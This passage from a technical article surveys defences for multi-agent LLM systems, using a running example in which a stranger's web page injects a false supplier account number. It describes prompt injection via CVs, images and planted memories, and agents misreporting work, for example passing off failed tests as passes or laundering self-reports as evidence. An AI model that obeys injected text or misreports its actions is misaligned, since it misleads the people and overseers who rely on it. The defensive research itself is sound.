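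5. Before sending anything, the software checks the company's policy. If only trusted messages may go to the payments agent, it blocks this one. Otherwise it sends the sentence with its U, and the payments agent's software can refuse to pay on the strength of it.

Paraphrasing can't remove this label, just as it can't remove the proposed MCP labels. The message would be labeled T in history one, where the agent read only the notice, and U in history two, where it read only the stranger's page. If the agent has read both, the message is labeled U, whichever source supplied the account number.

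Costa and colleagues also describe a richer label, the set of parties who could have written the data. When data is combined, the label becomes the union of the sets, so the message would carry {employee, Acme, stranger}. This set is an upper bound on the message's sources. If the software labelled every text correctly, anyone missing from the set wrote none of the text in the context. The stranger's presence in the set doesn't show whether his page determined the account number or had no effect.

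Costa and colleagues prove that this kind of tracking stops secrets from flowing directly into public data, but their proof does not cover leaks through an agent's choice and order of tool calls. Integrity tracking has a similar gap. If the stranger's page leads the research agent to send no message about a late delivery, the software has no message to label.

The full version of FIDES is designed to keep untrusted data out of the agent's context. When a tool returns data that is less trusted than the context, the software stores it in a variable and shows the agent only the variable's name. A second, "quarantined" model with no access to tools can read the variable and extract the account number into another variable. The agent can then have the software send that second variable to the payments agent without reading the number. The stranger's page can't change who receives the message,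 because the agent chose the recipient in a trusted context, but the account number is still labeled U.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary office tasks and 36 attacks. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent without label checks. By their count, none succeeded once the software enforced the company's policies. That count excludes attacks that change a text without changing the agent's actions or revealing a secret, and a false sentence about Acme's account could be such an attack. A company in this position has to check the labels on a message's contents as well as on the decision to send it.

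The table shows the percentage of tasks that each system completed when nobody was attacking it.

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic agent with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

GPT-4o is an old model and often misused the variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 16% more tasks than the basic agent with checks. But some of the failures were intended, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

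### How labels spread

Suppose four agents work in a chain, each passes its label on with its message, and each independently reads untrusted content 30% of the time. The final message is T only if none of the four did so. The share marked U is therefore

1 − (1 − 0.3)⁴ = 1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%.

With ten agents it would be 97%. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the end point as label explosion, where every piece of data carries every label and tracking the labels is no longer useful.

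Some of these labels are unnecessary, because models don't use everything they read. *Sightline* (Xu, Li et al., 2026) examined model calls in 2,103 families of open-source repositories and found that 12–14% of the inputs did not reach the output. Suppose each agent in the chain ignores 13% of the untrusted texts and messages it receives. Perfect labels would then mark about 61% of the final messages, down from 76%, so most of the U labels would be correct. An agent that reads 40 search results probably ignores far more than 13% of them, and better labels would help it more.

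### Regenerating the answer from fewer sources

The most direct way to remove an unnecessary label is to write the answer again without the untrusted text. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, do this in three steps:

1. The model answers with all the texts in its context.
2. The software measures how likely the model would have been to give that answer if it had seen only the trusted texts.
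3. If the answer is nearly as likely, the model writes a new one from the trusted texts alone. The software discards the first answer and returns the new one, marked T.

If the research agent had read both the notice and the stranger's page, it would probably write the same sentence without the page, so the payments agent would receive the sentence as trusted. If the research agent had read only the page, the sentence would stay untrusted (U).

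The check in the second step can be wrong, and an attacker may be able to fool it. But the second answer is still safe to mark as trusted, because the model wrote it without the untrusted texts in its input. The stranger's page can influence whether the software tries again, but not the words of the second answer.

With two labels, this takes one extra check and one extra answer. It takes much more computation if the company wants to know exactly which documents were needed. In one test, each question came with 14 documents, which gives 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible sets. Siddiqui and colleagues found the right sets for 86% of those questions. On news articles, their smaller model improved the label in 57% of the cases where an improvement was possible. Those tests used Llama-2, so a current model might do better. But it could improve the label for at most 647 of the 3,465 news questions, because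 the rest needed the less trusted article.

### Labels on plans and stored items

A label is also less likely to spread if it belongs to one item rather than a whole conversation. In *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), the agent writes a complete plan before it calls any tool. Each step is simple and states its inputs, so software can calculate a separate label for each result and reject an unsafe plan before any step runs. A summary of an untrusted email is untrusted, and so is every action in a branch that depends on untrusted data.

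SPA stores these labels with the data. In Girrens and Wang's example, an agent retrieves and stores an invoice from Acme on Monday that contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". The planner receives only a description of the stored item, such as its type and the purpose it served. When the plan retrieves the item, its original label comes back with it, and the check rejects the payment.

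This protection prevents agents from completing many tasks. On AgentDojo, the label checks cut successful attacks to zero, but also cut the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. On a version with several linked requests, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time and completion fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. Most of the lost tasks passed outside data to an action that required trusted data. More precise labels would not make those tasks succeed, because the actions depended on the outside data.

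### Labels for kinds of risk

*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) labels data and actions by what they could do instead of labeling data by who wrote it. The seven default labels include ones for reading credentials, sending data outside the company and overriding an agent's instructions. The labels follow the work from agent to agent. Software holds back irreversible actions until it can examine the whole chain, and it blocks combinations such as one agent reading a password, another rewriting it and a third trying to email it out.

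On four benchmarks, SafeFlow reduced the average success rate of attacks from 69.3% to 12.7%, and agents still completed 89–92% of harmless tasks. It added 3.7 model calls and 8.8 seconds to each harmful workflow. A language model helps assign the labels, so a labeling mistake can affect the final decision. The payments agent also could not tell from any of the seven labels whether account 4471 came from Acme or from the stranger.

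### Graded labels

A company could use more than two levels of trust. *APPA* (2026) uses an ordered scale of trust, and the label on an agent's work can only move down that scale. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that two-level labels are easy to reason about but lack the ordering that subtler rules need. Even with more levels, the label doesn't show whether the least trusted text affected the work.

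Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, try to measure that effect in bits. They make small changes to the numbers that represent a passage inside the model, and estimate how much the model's next word reveals about the changes. Near the original text, they approximate the model by a noisy channel with a matrix A, which describes how strongly the output responds. If the changes have variance τ, the information that passes through such a channel is

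½ log₂ det(I + τAAᵀ) bits,

where I is the identity matrix. In one example, a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend him at a salary of $200,000. The instruction contributes an estimated 82 bits to the agent's recommendation, compared with 27 for the employer's actual criteria.

Štorek and colleagues prove that their measure does not underestimate the flow, but the proof covers only small changes to the input. A passage can strongly affect the message even if small changes to it don't. Suppose the research agent copies "4471" from the stranger's page and the model is 99.9% sure of each digit. A slight change to the page will hardly alter that probability, although a page with a different number would have produced a different message. Xu and colleagues show that measures of this type shrink in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the word the model wrote.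 At 99.9% certainty the factor is 0.001, and at 50% it is 0.5. Štorek and colleagues still report near-perfect detection on three benchmarks of attacks and privacy leaks, so the weakness may matter more for copied facts than for injected instructions.

Sightline, the system by Xu and colleagues, instead examines the model's *attention*, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words. They prove that a small change to a passage can affect the output only through attention to it. But a model may attend to a passage without using it, so Sightline is trained on annotated examples to recognize which kinds of attention indicate use. When Xu and colleagues set it to miss about 1% of the inputs that mattered, it removed 44–66% of the unnecessary labels and took 0.12–0.20 seconds per call.

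That 1% is an average over calls similar to the ones used to set the threshold. In a chain of four agents, a source would have to pass four such checks, and about 4% of sources would be lost (1 − 0.99⁴). A stranger who can test his page against the same system could look for wording that it misses. Sightline stopped every attack in the agent test by Xu and colleagues, but the statistical guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who adapts to it.

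### Who may upgrade a label?

If labels could only become less trusted, they would eventually stop most useful work. *Endorsement* means deliberately relabelling an untrusted value as trusted for a particular purpose. The simplest case is a value from a short list. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), an agent reads an untrusted email and assigns it a category to use in the subject line of its reply. The software endorses the category only after matching it to a small set of known tags, so the sender can influence which tag the agent picks but can't insert their own text.

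*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) gives a general test for endorsement. An attacker may be able to make an endorsement fail, but must not be able to get a value of their choice endorsed. Asking a second language model whether a value looks right does not pass this test, because the value can contain text that causes the model to approve it.

For the same reason, an agent should not be able to endorse its own conclusions. In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026), a model may propose a value, such as a file path or an approval number, but the value stays untrusted until ordinary trusted code puts it in a standard form and checks it against trusted records. The code then releases the value for one field only. The authority to endorse a value therefore belongs to whoever sets the policy and writes that code, or to a person the policy names.

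FIDES can also account for how much information a value can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, which is too little to contain a prompt injection, so a policy might allow one from an untrusted page. A wrong answer can still do damage, though, if the question is whether to pay an invoice.

Code could endorse account 4471 if it were already on the company's list of verified accounts for Acme. The list has to be specific to Acme, or the stranger could redirect the payment to another supplier. Even a legitimate new account won't be on the list, so the code won't endorse it until someone has checked the number another way.

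### Labels signed by the protocol layer

All of these systems need to stop agents from tampering with labels. In *Agentic AI Defense*, Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026) propose *decode-time provenance binding*, which adds signed labels to the software that carries MCP calls. They are concerned with attacks that hide an instruction in an image, such as the logo in an email signature. Filters that scan text miss the instruction because it becomes readable only when a tool decodes the image. Agents may then treat the result as ordinary output from another agent.

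The defence tracks where content came from and does not try to detect hidden instructions. The company lists every tool that decodes content. Whenever one of them runs, the MCP layer creates and signs a record containing the label "untrusted", the tool's name and the inputs. Anything computed from the tool's output also counts as untrusted. The layer keeps its own ledger of what has entered each agent's context. If an agent later requests a critical action, such as a payment, the layer checks the ledger and blocks the action if it finds an untrusted origin.

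Yocam and colleagues tried 24 attacks. All of them succeeded without a defence, 15 succeeded against a keyword scanner, and none succeeded against the signed labels. Plain taint tracking without signatures also stopped all 24. The signatures and the ledger helped when an agent was itself compromised. Signatures prevented the agent from forging a "trusted" label for a remote system that had no access to the ledger, and the ledger prevented it from presenting a genuine "trusted" label that belonged to unrelated data.

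The design also has a form of endorsement, in which a person or a policy can clear one specific value and the layer logs the decision. This raised the number of legitimate tasks completed from two to all three, which is encouraging, but the test was very small.

In the Acme example, the design would probably treat the stranger's page as trusted by default, because the page is plain text from a normal web search and only the listed decoding tools trigger an untrusted label. The company would have to add its search tool to the list. The ledger also covers only messages that pass through the layer, so if the research agent paraphrases a decoded text and sends it outside the layer, the label is lost. Yocam and colleagues suggest closing part of this gap with the FIDES rule, which marks everything an agent writes once its context contains untrusted data.

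### What can another organisation verify?

In the example so far, one company runs both agents. Suppose instead that the payments agent belongs to an outside accounting firm, which receives the sentence about account 4471 with the label T.

Yocam and colleagues sign their labels with an HMAC, a code that the same secret key both creates and checks. If the company shared that key, the firm could verify labels but could also forge them. For systems on several hosts, they suggest an ordinary public-key signature instead, which the firm could verify but not forge. The firm could then confirm that the company's software issued the label, but not that the software recorded everything the agent read or that the company's definition of "trusted" matches the firm's. Relying on the company's record of what its agent read is better than relying on the agent's own account, but a dishonest company could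 still change its software to mark everything T.

*Attested hardware* addresses that possibility. Some processors can run a program in isolation, compute a hash of its code, and sign the hash with a key built into the chip. The signed statement can also include hashes of the program's inputs and outputs. If the company ran its label-tracking software and its model this way, the firm could compare the signed hash with the hash of a published version to confirm that this software had calculated the label. In 2024 tests on Nvidia's H100 chips, the protected mode slowed most language model queries by less than 10%.

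The firm would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever has physical access to the machine. The TEE.fail attack, published in October 2025, extracted signing keys from Intel servers with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Attestation also can't correct a wrong label on an input. If an employee saves the stranger's page in a folder that the software treats as trusted, the attested software will still calculate T.

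A *zero-knowledge proof of inference* needs no special hardware. The company publishes hashes of the model's weights w (the numbers that training produced) and the context x. It then proves that it knows some w and x with those hashes for which

M(w, x, r) = y,

where M is the procedure for running the model, r the random choices and y the output. The firm learns that the equation holds, but doesn't see the weights or the context.

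These proofs are still slow to generate for large models. zkLLM, a system from 2024, took up to 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, while the pass itself takes well under a second. zkGPT, from 2025, took less than 25 seconds, but for GPT-2, a model about a hundredth of that size. An agent may call a much larger model dozens of times during one task.

Both methods can show that a particular model wrote the sentence from a particular context. If that context contains both Acme's notice and the stranger's page, the proof is valid whichever one supplied the account number. A firm that received the notice, the page and access to the model could rerun the model without the page, much as Siddiqui and colleagues do. But the company running the agent may not want to share everything the agent read.

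Besides its context, a model draws on the text it was trained on, and some of that text may have come from the stranger. If he had put "Acme's payment account is 4471" on enough web pages, a model trained on them might write the sentence even when its context contained only trusted texts. FIDES assumes that the model is trustworthy, so it would mark the message T. A hash of the weights would identify the model, but it would not show which training texts the account number came from.

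## Can a claim be checked without knowing where the agent got it?

Even a complete record of what the research agent read can leave several possible sources for one sentence. For some messages, the receiver can avoid this problem by asking for evidence that the message is true. If an agent reports that the refund tests passed, a receiver with a trustworthy record of the test run doesn't need to know what led the agent to say so.

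Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), a protocol Ghosh proposed in October 2026, is built on this idea. A PCM message contains specific claims, and each can come with records that support it.

### How a message carries evidence

In PCM the agent has no signing key. A separate service, the signer, holds the keys and keeps a log that the agent can't write to. Suppose an agent wants to tell another agent that the refund tests passed:

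1. The agent asks to run `pytest tests/test_refund.py`, a command that runs a set of software tests. The signer checks the company's policy and logs its decision.
2. Another program, the executor, runs the command and reports the result to the signer, which logs that too.
3. The signer combines the hashes of all the log's records in a Merkle tree, as in the quotable signatures described earlier, and signs the root.
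4. The agent writes a message with the claim `tests_passed` and attaches the records of the decision and the result. Each record comes with an *inclusion proof*, which consists of the other hashes needed to compute the root. For a log of n records this takes at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ hashes, or 20 for a million records.
5. The signer checks that the message names the right sender, then signs all of it, including the evidence.
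6. The receiver verifies the signature and the inclusion proofs, and checks whether the records support the claim. It needs the signer's public key but doesn't have to contact anyone.

The receiver's software gives each claim one of three results:

- *Proven*: a record written by someone other than the agent establishes exactly what the claim states.
- *Unproven*: the claim has no evidence, rests only on the agent's own report, or goes further than its evidence. For example, a record of an attempt to connect to a website doesn't prove that the connection succeeded.
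- *Failed*: the claim is malformed, its evidence doesn't verify, or no record supports it.

The receiver must reject a message if any claim in it fails. If no claim fails but at least one is unproven, the receiver may accept the message as testimony.

In version 0.1, an agent can make only four types of claim: that a test command succeeded, that a named person approved a call, that the agent reached a certain host on the network, or that it wrote a file with certain contents. Each type has an exact rule. For example, the command `pytest || true` reports success whether or not the tests pass, so a claim based on it fails even if the executor ran the command.

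The overhead is small. A message with one claim takes up about 4 to 6 kilobytes, and the receiver can verify it in about a millisecond. The sender may have to wait about a second for a signed root that covers its latest records.

### Why the agent's own report never counts

Agents also run some tools themselves and report the results to the signer. The signer logs these reports, so a log record can be correctly signed even if the agent made up the result. If receivers treated such a record as proof, an agent could support any claim by first reporting it to the signer. This would be a form of semantic laundering, because the claim would gain status without gaining any evidence.

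PCM prevents this with a field that shows who reported each result. The signer sets it to T1 if the report came from the agent and T2 if it came from an executor or another approved program. An agent can write "T2" inside its own report, but the receiver's software reads only the field the signer set. Ghosh proves that if the signer is honest, T1 results alone can never make a claim proven.

Other record formats have the same weakness when the agent supplies some of the content. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) defines signed records of whether a policy allowed a tool call. The agent chooses the value of one optional field, which groups the steps of a task. The draft warns that the signature protects this field from later changes but does not show that the value is accurate.

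Agents can also mislead with the names they give their calls. An agent could ask to read a harmless file, name the request "refund-81-approved", and get Alice to approve it. It could then claim, truthfully, that Alice approved "refund-81-approved". An early draft of PCM counted this as proof. The current version also requires the record of the request Alice answered and the record of the tool the agent asked to use.

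### Permission to act

PCM keeps an agent's permissions separate from its claims about what happened. Permission comes as a *grant*, which the signer issues only after a person has approved its exact terms. Alice might approve refunds of up to $200 on order 81 for the next hour. If she allows it, the agent can pass the grant to another agent, but only on the same or narrower terms. If C is the set of conditions in the original grant, C′ the set in the new one, and Sat(C) the set of requests that satisfy C, then the rule is

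Sat(C′) ⊆ Sat(C).

The first agent could therefore give the second a limit of $150 but not $500. The receiver checks every grant in the chain and rejects any that is wider than the one before, even if the signer issued it by mistake. Nobody can revoke a grant, but the original expires within 24 hours.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* records permission for purchases in signed *mandates*. If the user is present, they see the final basket and sign a mandate for it. If they will be absent, they sign an "open" mandate beforehand, with their limits and the agent's public key. The agent later chooses what to buy and signs a "closed" mandate for it. Before completing the sale, the merchant uses ordinary code to check that the purchase is within the limits. The user must give consent on a screen that no language model controls. Version 0.2 does not cover one agent passing a mandate to another.

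Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026) is a similar format, developed with Google. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to buy a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse. Software can enforce the price limit and the choice of shop, but the brand, colour and size are only descriptive. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, describes the format as producing a tamper-resistant record of what the user authorised. The record does not show why the agent chose a particular racket. Text on a stranger's web page could lead the agent to buy a bad one for $299 from the approved shop, and every signature would still verify.

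A mandate could still stop the theft in the Acme example. If the manager's mandate listed the approved payees and the stranger was not among them, a payment to him would break its terms. Nobody would need to know what the research agent had read.

### The benchmark

To test PCM, Ghosh built a benchmark of 926 messages, 712 of which are lies in 16 classes. The messages come from real test runs, web requests, file writes and approvals, and Ghosh labelled each one by what actually happened. The lies include invented events, failures reported as successes, edited records, repeated messages, widened grants and misleading spellings of web addresses.

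Ghosh compared PCM with several other schemes, including SCITT, the architecture for public logs that the IETF published as a standards-track document in June 2026. The IETF compares registering a statement in such a log to having it notarised. The log service checks that a signed statement meets its policy, adds it to the log, and returns a receipt proving it is there. The service does not need to read the statement, which may be encrypted.

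| Receiver's checks | Lies accepted | What the checks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Plain A2A | 712 (100%) | Nothing |
| A2A with signed cards | 712 (100%) | Nothing |
| HTTP Message Signatures with replay checks | 682 (96%) | Some repeated messages |
| SCITT receipts | 550 (77%) | Mostly forged, edited or missing records |
| Verifiable Intent mandates | 509 (71%) | Mostly false claims of permission |
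| AP2 mandates | 504 (71%) | Mostly false claims of permission |
| AP2, SCITT and HTTP Message Signatures together | 365 (51%) | Lies that at least one of the three caught |
| PCM | 10 (1.4%) | All but ten lies that relied on outdated evidence |

Signed cards and HTTP Message Signatures identify the sender, but a lying sender can sign a false message with its own key. SCITT receipts prove that a record is in the log, but SCITT has no rule for deciding whether the record supports the claim. A sender could therefore attach a genuine record of a failed test to the claim that the test passed. PCM's main advantage is that it has such a rule for each type of claim.

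PCM rejected 626 of the lies, marked 76 as unproven and accepted ten. The ten it accepted all cited events that had happened but were later undone. In five of them, the sender cited a passing test run, although the tests failed after someone changed the code. The other five cited an old version of a file. Receivers can reduce this problem by refusing old evidence, and a receiver that has the file can check its hash directly. Ghosh has also designed a future version of PCM in which the sender must include every record since the claimed event, so that it can't leave out a later failure.

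### Weaknesses in the comparison

Ghosh designed PCM, chose the classes of lies and built the benchmark, so the benchmark may favour lies PCM was designed to catch. Ghosh also added the rival protocols after seeing the first results, and modelled them from their specifications instead of running their software.

The totals depend heavily on which lies the benchmark includes. AP2 is a protocol for purchases, but 450 of the 712 lies concern tests, hosts or files, for which it has no mandates. It accepted all 450. Of the remaining 262, it accepted 54, though Ghosh estimates that a more faithful model would have accepted 103. Those figures are more relevant than the total of 504 to a company that only wants to check permission for purchases.

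Two of the four hypotheses that Ghosh set before the first run also failed. They were that PCM would accept no lies and that it would prove at least 99% of honest claims with suitable evidence. It proved 76 of 78 (97.4%). In the other two cases, a web request reached the right host but got a "page not found" error, which PCM records as a failed request. The remaining two hypotheses held. All 72 claims that rested only on an agent's own report stayed unproven, and two separately written verifiers agreed on all 926 messages.

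The figure of ten lies comes from a version of PCM that Ghosh had already improved using the benchmark. In the first run, PCM accepted 23 of 687 lies, and 13 of those did not involve outdated evidence. In some of them, the sender used Alice's approval of a smaller refund to support a larger one. Ghosh fixed these problems and reran the benchmark on an expanded version of the same dataset. PCM might do worse on new kinds of lies.

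### Trusting the signer

PCM's guarantees assume that the signer is honest. Anyone who steals the signer's key can forge messages, grants and log records. Independent witnesses can help by signing each new root only if it is consistent with the roots they saw before, which makes it hard to rewrite the log unnoticed. But witnesses do not check whether the records are true, and they do not sign messages or grants.

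If the payments agent belongs to an outside accounting firm, the firm has to trust a signer that the company may run itself. The attested hardware described earlier can reduce this problem. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) describes cMCP, which uses this hardware to check MCP tool calls against a policy and to produce signed records of the agent's calls and the policy decision on each one. The records do not yet cover what happens inside the tool's server, and the hardware can't show that the policy is good.

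### Receipts from services and tools

The service that an agent calls could sign the record instead. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes Sello, a system in which the service signs a receipt containing hashes of the request and its response, encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. The owner can later find the receipts and compare them with the agent's account of what it did. An attacker who controls both the agent and the company running it still can't forge a receipt without the service's key.

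Sello needs every service involved to cooperate, and no service had adopted it when Figuera wrote in May 2026. An agent that uses only services that don't issue receipts leaves no trace. A dishonest service can sign a false receipt, and the log's operator can return only ten of twenty matching receipts. The inclusion proofs for those ten would be correct but wouldn't show that the other ten were missing.

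In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Basu (2026) uses receipts to catch an agent's mistakes before its user sees them. In Basu's NabaOS system, the software that runs the agent's tools makes a receipt for each call, with details such as the number of results. The model labels each claim in its answer with its basis, such as a tool's output, an inference, an outside source or a search that found nothing. The software then compares the claims with the receipts. For example, it can check the number if the agent says that Alice sent three emails. For a claim that Alice seems worried, it can check that her emails exist and mark the claim as an inference.

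Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 artificial examples, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. NabaOS caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened, 87.6% of wrong counts and 78.4% of invented sources. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six types of error had equal numbers of examples and their detection rates average 87%. About 4% of the correct answers triggered a false alarm.

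These receipts are less useful between organisations because NabaOS protects them with an HMAC instead of a public-key signature. Basu also notes that they can miss a subtly misleading paraphrase and do not show whether the agent's reasoning is sound. In both histories of the Acme example, the research agent correctly reports the number it read, so NabaOS could find no mismatch.

### What can the payments agent check about Acme?

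"Acme's payment account is now 4471" is not one of PCM's four types of claim. The research agent could still include it in a PCM message as ordinary text. The signer would sign it with the rest of the message, but the receiver's software would not check whether it was true.

True claims could make the sentence look better supported than it is. In history two, the stranger's page might include an instruction to visit Acme's website before reporting the new account. The research agent could then prove that it had reached Acme's website, and the payments agent's software would accept the message even though the account number was still the stranger's. The record shows that the visit happened, but not that it influenced the sentence. A receipt from Acme's website wouldn't show that either, although its hash could at least identify the page that the site returned.

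The research agent could also prove that a manager approved changing Acme's account to 4471. But if the manager relied on the research agent's sentence, the manager could have approved the stranger's account.

To check the number itself, the company could combine PCM with the earlier rule that only a notice signed by the supplier can change the supplier's account. This would need a new type of claim, which an executor would support by fetching the notice, verifying Acme's signature and recording the number. If Acme had moved to account 4471, the claim would be proven even if the research agent had first seen the number on a stranger's page.

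### Which messages can become checkable claims?

A message can become a checkable claim if software can compare it with a record, a signed document or the result of a calculation. Many messages that lead directly to an action are like this, because the action needs exact details such as an account number or an amount. Most other messages are only partly checkable, as in these examples:

| Message | What software could check | What still rests on the agent's word |
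|---|---|---|
| The refund tests passed. | An executor ran the command and it succeeded. | The tests cover the code that matters. |
| Acme delivered late three times in May. | Signed delivery records show three late deliveries. | The records are complete. |
| No other supplier is cheaper. | The agent looked up prices at certain suppliers. | It did not overlook a cheaper one. |
| Acme may soon go out of business. | The financial figures that the agent cites are correct. | The figures support the forecast. |
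| The company should replace Acme. | The facts offered as reasons are correct. | The advice is good, and the agent left out nothing important. |

Claims that something did not happen are hard to prove because the sender chooses which records to attach. PCM 0.1 cannot prove any such claim. For example, a complete log could show that an agent made no other payments through one system, but not that it made none elsewhere.

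Advice and analysis depend on judgment, so the receiver cannot tell whether they are right by checking any record. An agent can still separate the facts from the judgment, which lets the receiver check the facts and treat the rest as testimony. But even if every fact is correct, a stranger could have shaped the advice by influencing which facts the agent looked for, as in the earlier example of Acme's late deliveries.

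## Can the source of an idea be recovered from the text itself?

Suppose the research agent advises the company to replace Acme. Every fact in its message is correct, but the company suspects that a stranger's page influenced the advice. Nobody labelled the sources at the time, so an investigator has to work backwards from the message and whatever logs exist. Several methods attempt this, and judging them requires defining what counts as the right answer.

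### What counts as a source?

Provenance of meaning, as defined earlier, depends on whether different sources would have led to a different message. To make this precise, the investigator has to choose a feature of the message, such as the account number it gives, and an alternative to the source. Let C be everything the agent read, and let C′ be the same context with a set of texts S replaced by the alternative. Then S shaped the feature f if

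Pr[f | C] ≠ Pr[f | C′].

In history two of the Acme example, f is "the message gives account 4471", S is the stranger's page, and the alternative could be a page that gives account 5820.

The choice of feature matters because nearly everything in the context affects some feature of the message. For example, the research agent would not have sent a message without the employee's request, but the request did not affect the number in the message.

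The simplest alternative is to remove a text and put nothing in its place. This gives the *leave-one-out* score, which *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) writes for an answer Y, a question X and a text cᵢ as

sᵢ = log p(Y | C, X) − log p(Y | C without cᵢ, X).

If the agent writes the Acme sentence 60% of the time with the stranger's page and 1% of the time without it, the page's score is log(60/1), or about 4.1. Scoring texts this way normally takes one extra model call for each text. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) gives an algorithm whose number of calls depends on the desired accuracy instead of the number of texts, if the model has a property called stability.

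### Two sources that say the same thing

Suppose the agent read both Acme's notice and the stranger's page, and both gave account 4471. Removing either one alone might lower the probability of the sentence only from 60% to 59%, for a score of about 0.02. Both texts would look irrelevant, although removing both would lower the probability to 1%.

S can therefore contain several texts. But an agent that read 40 search results has 2⁴⁰ possible sets, about a trillion, which is too many to test. Sources also often agree. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026), a study of long documents, looked at questions whose answer appeared on more than one page. For half of them, the top five search results included both the original page and a copy.

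Repetition can also cause the opposite error. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) found that methods based on removing pieces of text can give a repeated passage too much credit, because each copy is another piece to remove.

### A fact the model already knew

Suppose the stranger's page also mentions that Acme makes brake pads, which the model learned in training. Removing the page would not change what the agent writes, even if the agent took the fact from the page. Replacing "brake pads" with "tyres" on the page is a better test. If the agent then writes "tyres", it was relying on the page.

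Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, ran this test on six open models with up to about 15 billion parameters. The models answered questions from five retrieved passages and cited them. Abbas and colleagues then replaced a value in the passages, usually a date, with a false one and asked again. A model that repeated the original value was using its memory. This happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of classifiable claims, depending on the model. In the four largest models, 89–100% of the answers from memory still carried a citation.

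The result also depends on how far the false value is from the true one. One model with seven billion parameters answered from memory 4.6% of the time when the date was moved by 2–5 years, 8.2% at 18–40 years and 16.3% at 120–200 years. Presumably the model relied on the passage less as the date became less plausible. Whether a model used a page therefore has no single answer until someone specifies what the page would have contained instead.

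The test can also change the behavior it measures. In about a quarter of its records, the largest model gave both dates and wrote that the source looked wrong. It is also easy to leave traces of the original when editing a passage. In an early version of the test, a passage whose date had been changed to 2029 could still be titled "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting the titles roughly halved the measured rates.

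Abbas and colleagues then compared ten ways to detect answers that came from memory without using this test. They scored each by the chance that it ranks an answer from memory above an answer from the passages, so guessing scores 0.5. Leave-one-out scored 0.54–0.67. Checking whether a passage supports the answer averaged 0.51. The best methods compared the model's probabilities at the disputed word with and without the passages, and averaged 0.79.

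Even those methods mostly detected what the model knew. Without any passages, the seven-billion-parameter model could produce the original value for 220 claims, but when given the altered passage, it followed the passage for 191 of them. Even at the detector's best setting, fewer than half of the answers it flagged came from memory.

An investigator who can see inside the model may do better. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) used the numbers in a model's internal layers to tell memory from retrieved text. The best single layer scored between 0.75 and 0.90 on the same kind of scale, depending on the model, though in small tests of 50 examples. The measure in bits by Štorek and colleagues needs similar access, which companies that rent a model over the internet usually don't have.

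### A source that leaves no words behind

In the earlier example, the stranger's page tells the research agent to report Acme's late deliveries but not its competitor's. The feature to test is a choice, such as whether the message mentions the competitor. Removing the page would change that choice, so the page counts as a source even though nothing in the message resembles it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* likewise concludes from research on agent security that influence can make behaviour unsafe even when the content looks harmless.

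The definition works here, but it is hard to apply because the investigator has to think of the right feature.

If the agent saved a note in memory based on the page, deleting the page will not change the agent's later messages. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that learn from experience, describes an attack called SkillJack that turns planted records into a reusable procedure. The attack still worked in 80% of cases after the records were deleted. A proper test therefore has to start again from a point before the agent read the page.

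### How NeuroTaint traces sources

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, describe NeuroTaint, a system from April 2026 that looks for all these kinds of influence in an agent's logs. The company first lists its *sources*, meaning tools that may return an attacker's text, and its *sinks*, meaning tools that can do damage, such as sending an email. NeuroTaint then works in four steps:

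1. **Build a graph.** Each tool call becomes a node, and links show how outside text entered the context and where it went. When the agent saves a note, NeuroTaint saves the note's source labels with it. A page that the agent read on Monday therefore stays connected to a message it sends on Thursday.
2. **Match the wording.** NeuroTaint adds a unique random string to each source text as it arrives, then looks for that string in what the agent sends to a sink. It also measures how much of the original wording survives in the same order.
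3. **Match the meaning.** A small model converts each text into a list of numbers, e, that represents its meaning. Two texts match if their cosine similarity, e₁·e₂ / (‖e₁‖‖e₂‖), is at least 0.60 in ordinary cases. NeuroTaint also compares long pages piece by piece, so that one planted sentence doesn't get lost among harmless ones.
4. **Look for indirect influence.** If nothing matches, NeuroTaint replaces the source in the log with a neutral placeholder, such as "No relevant information found." A language model then judges whether the agent would still have made the same call. If not, NeuroTaint reports the source as an influence.

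The last step applies the counterfactual definition, but it has a model predict what the agent would have done, which is less reliable than running the agent again. It also replaces sources one at a time. If two pages gave the same instruction, the model could correctly predict that replacing either page alone would not change what the agent did, and NeuroTaint would miss both.

### TaintBench

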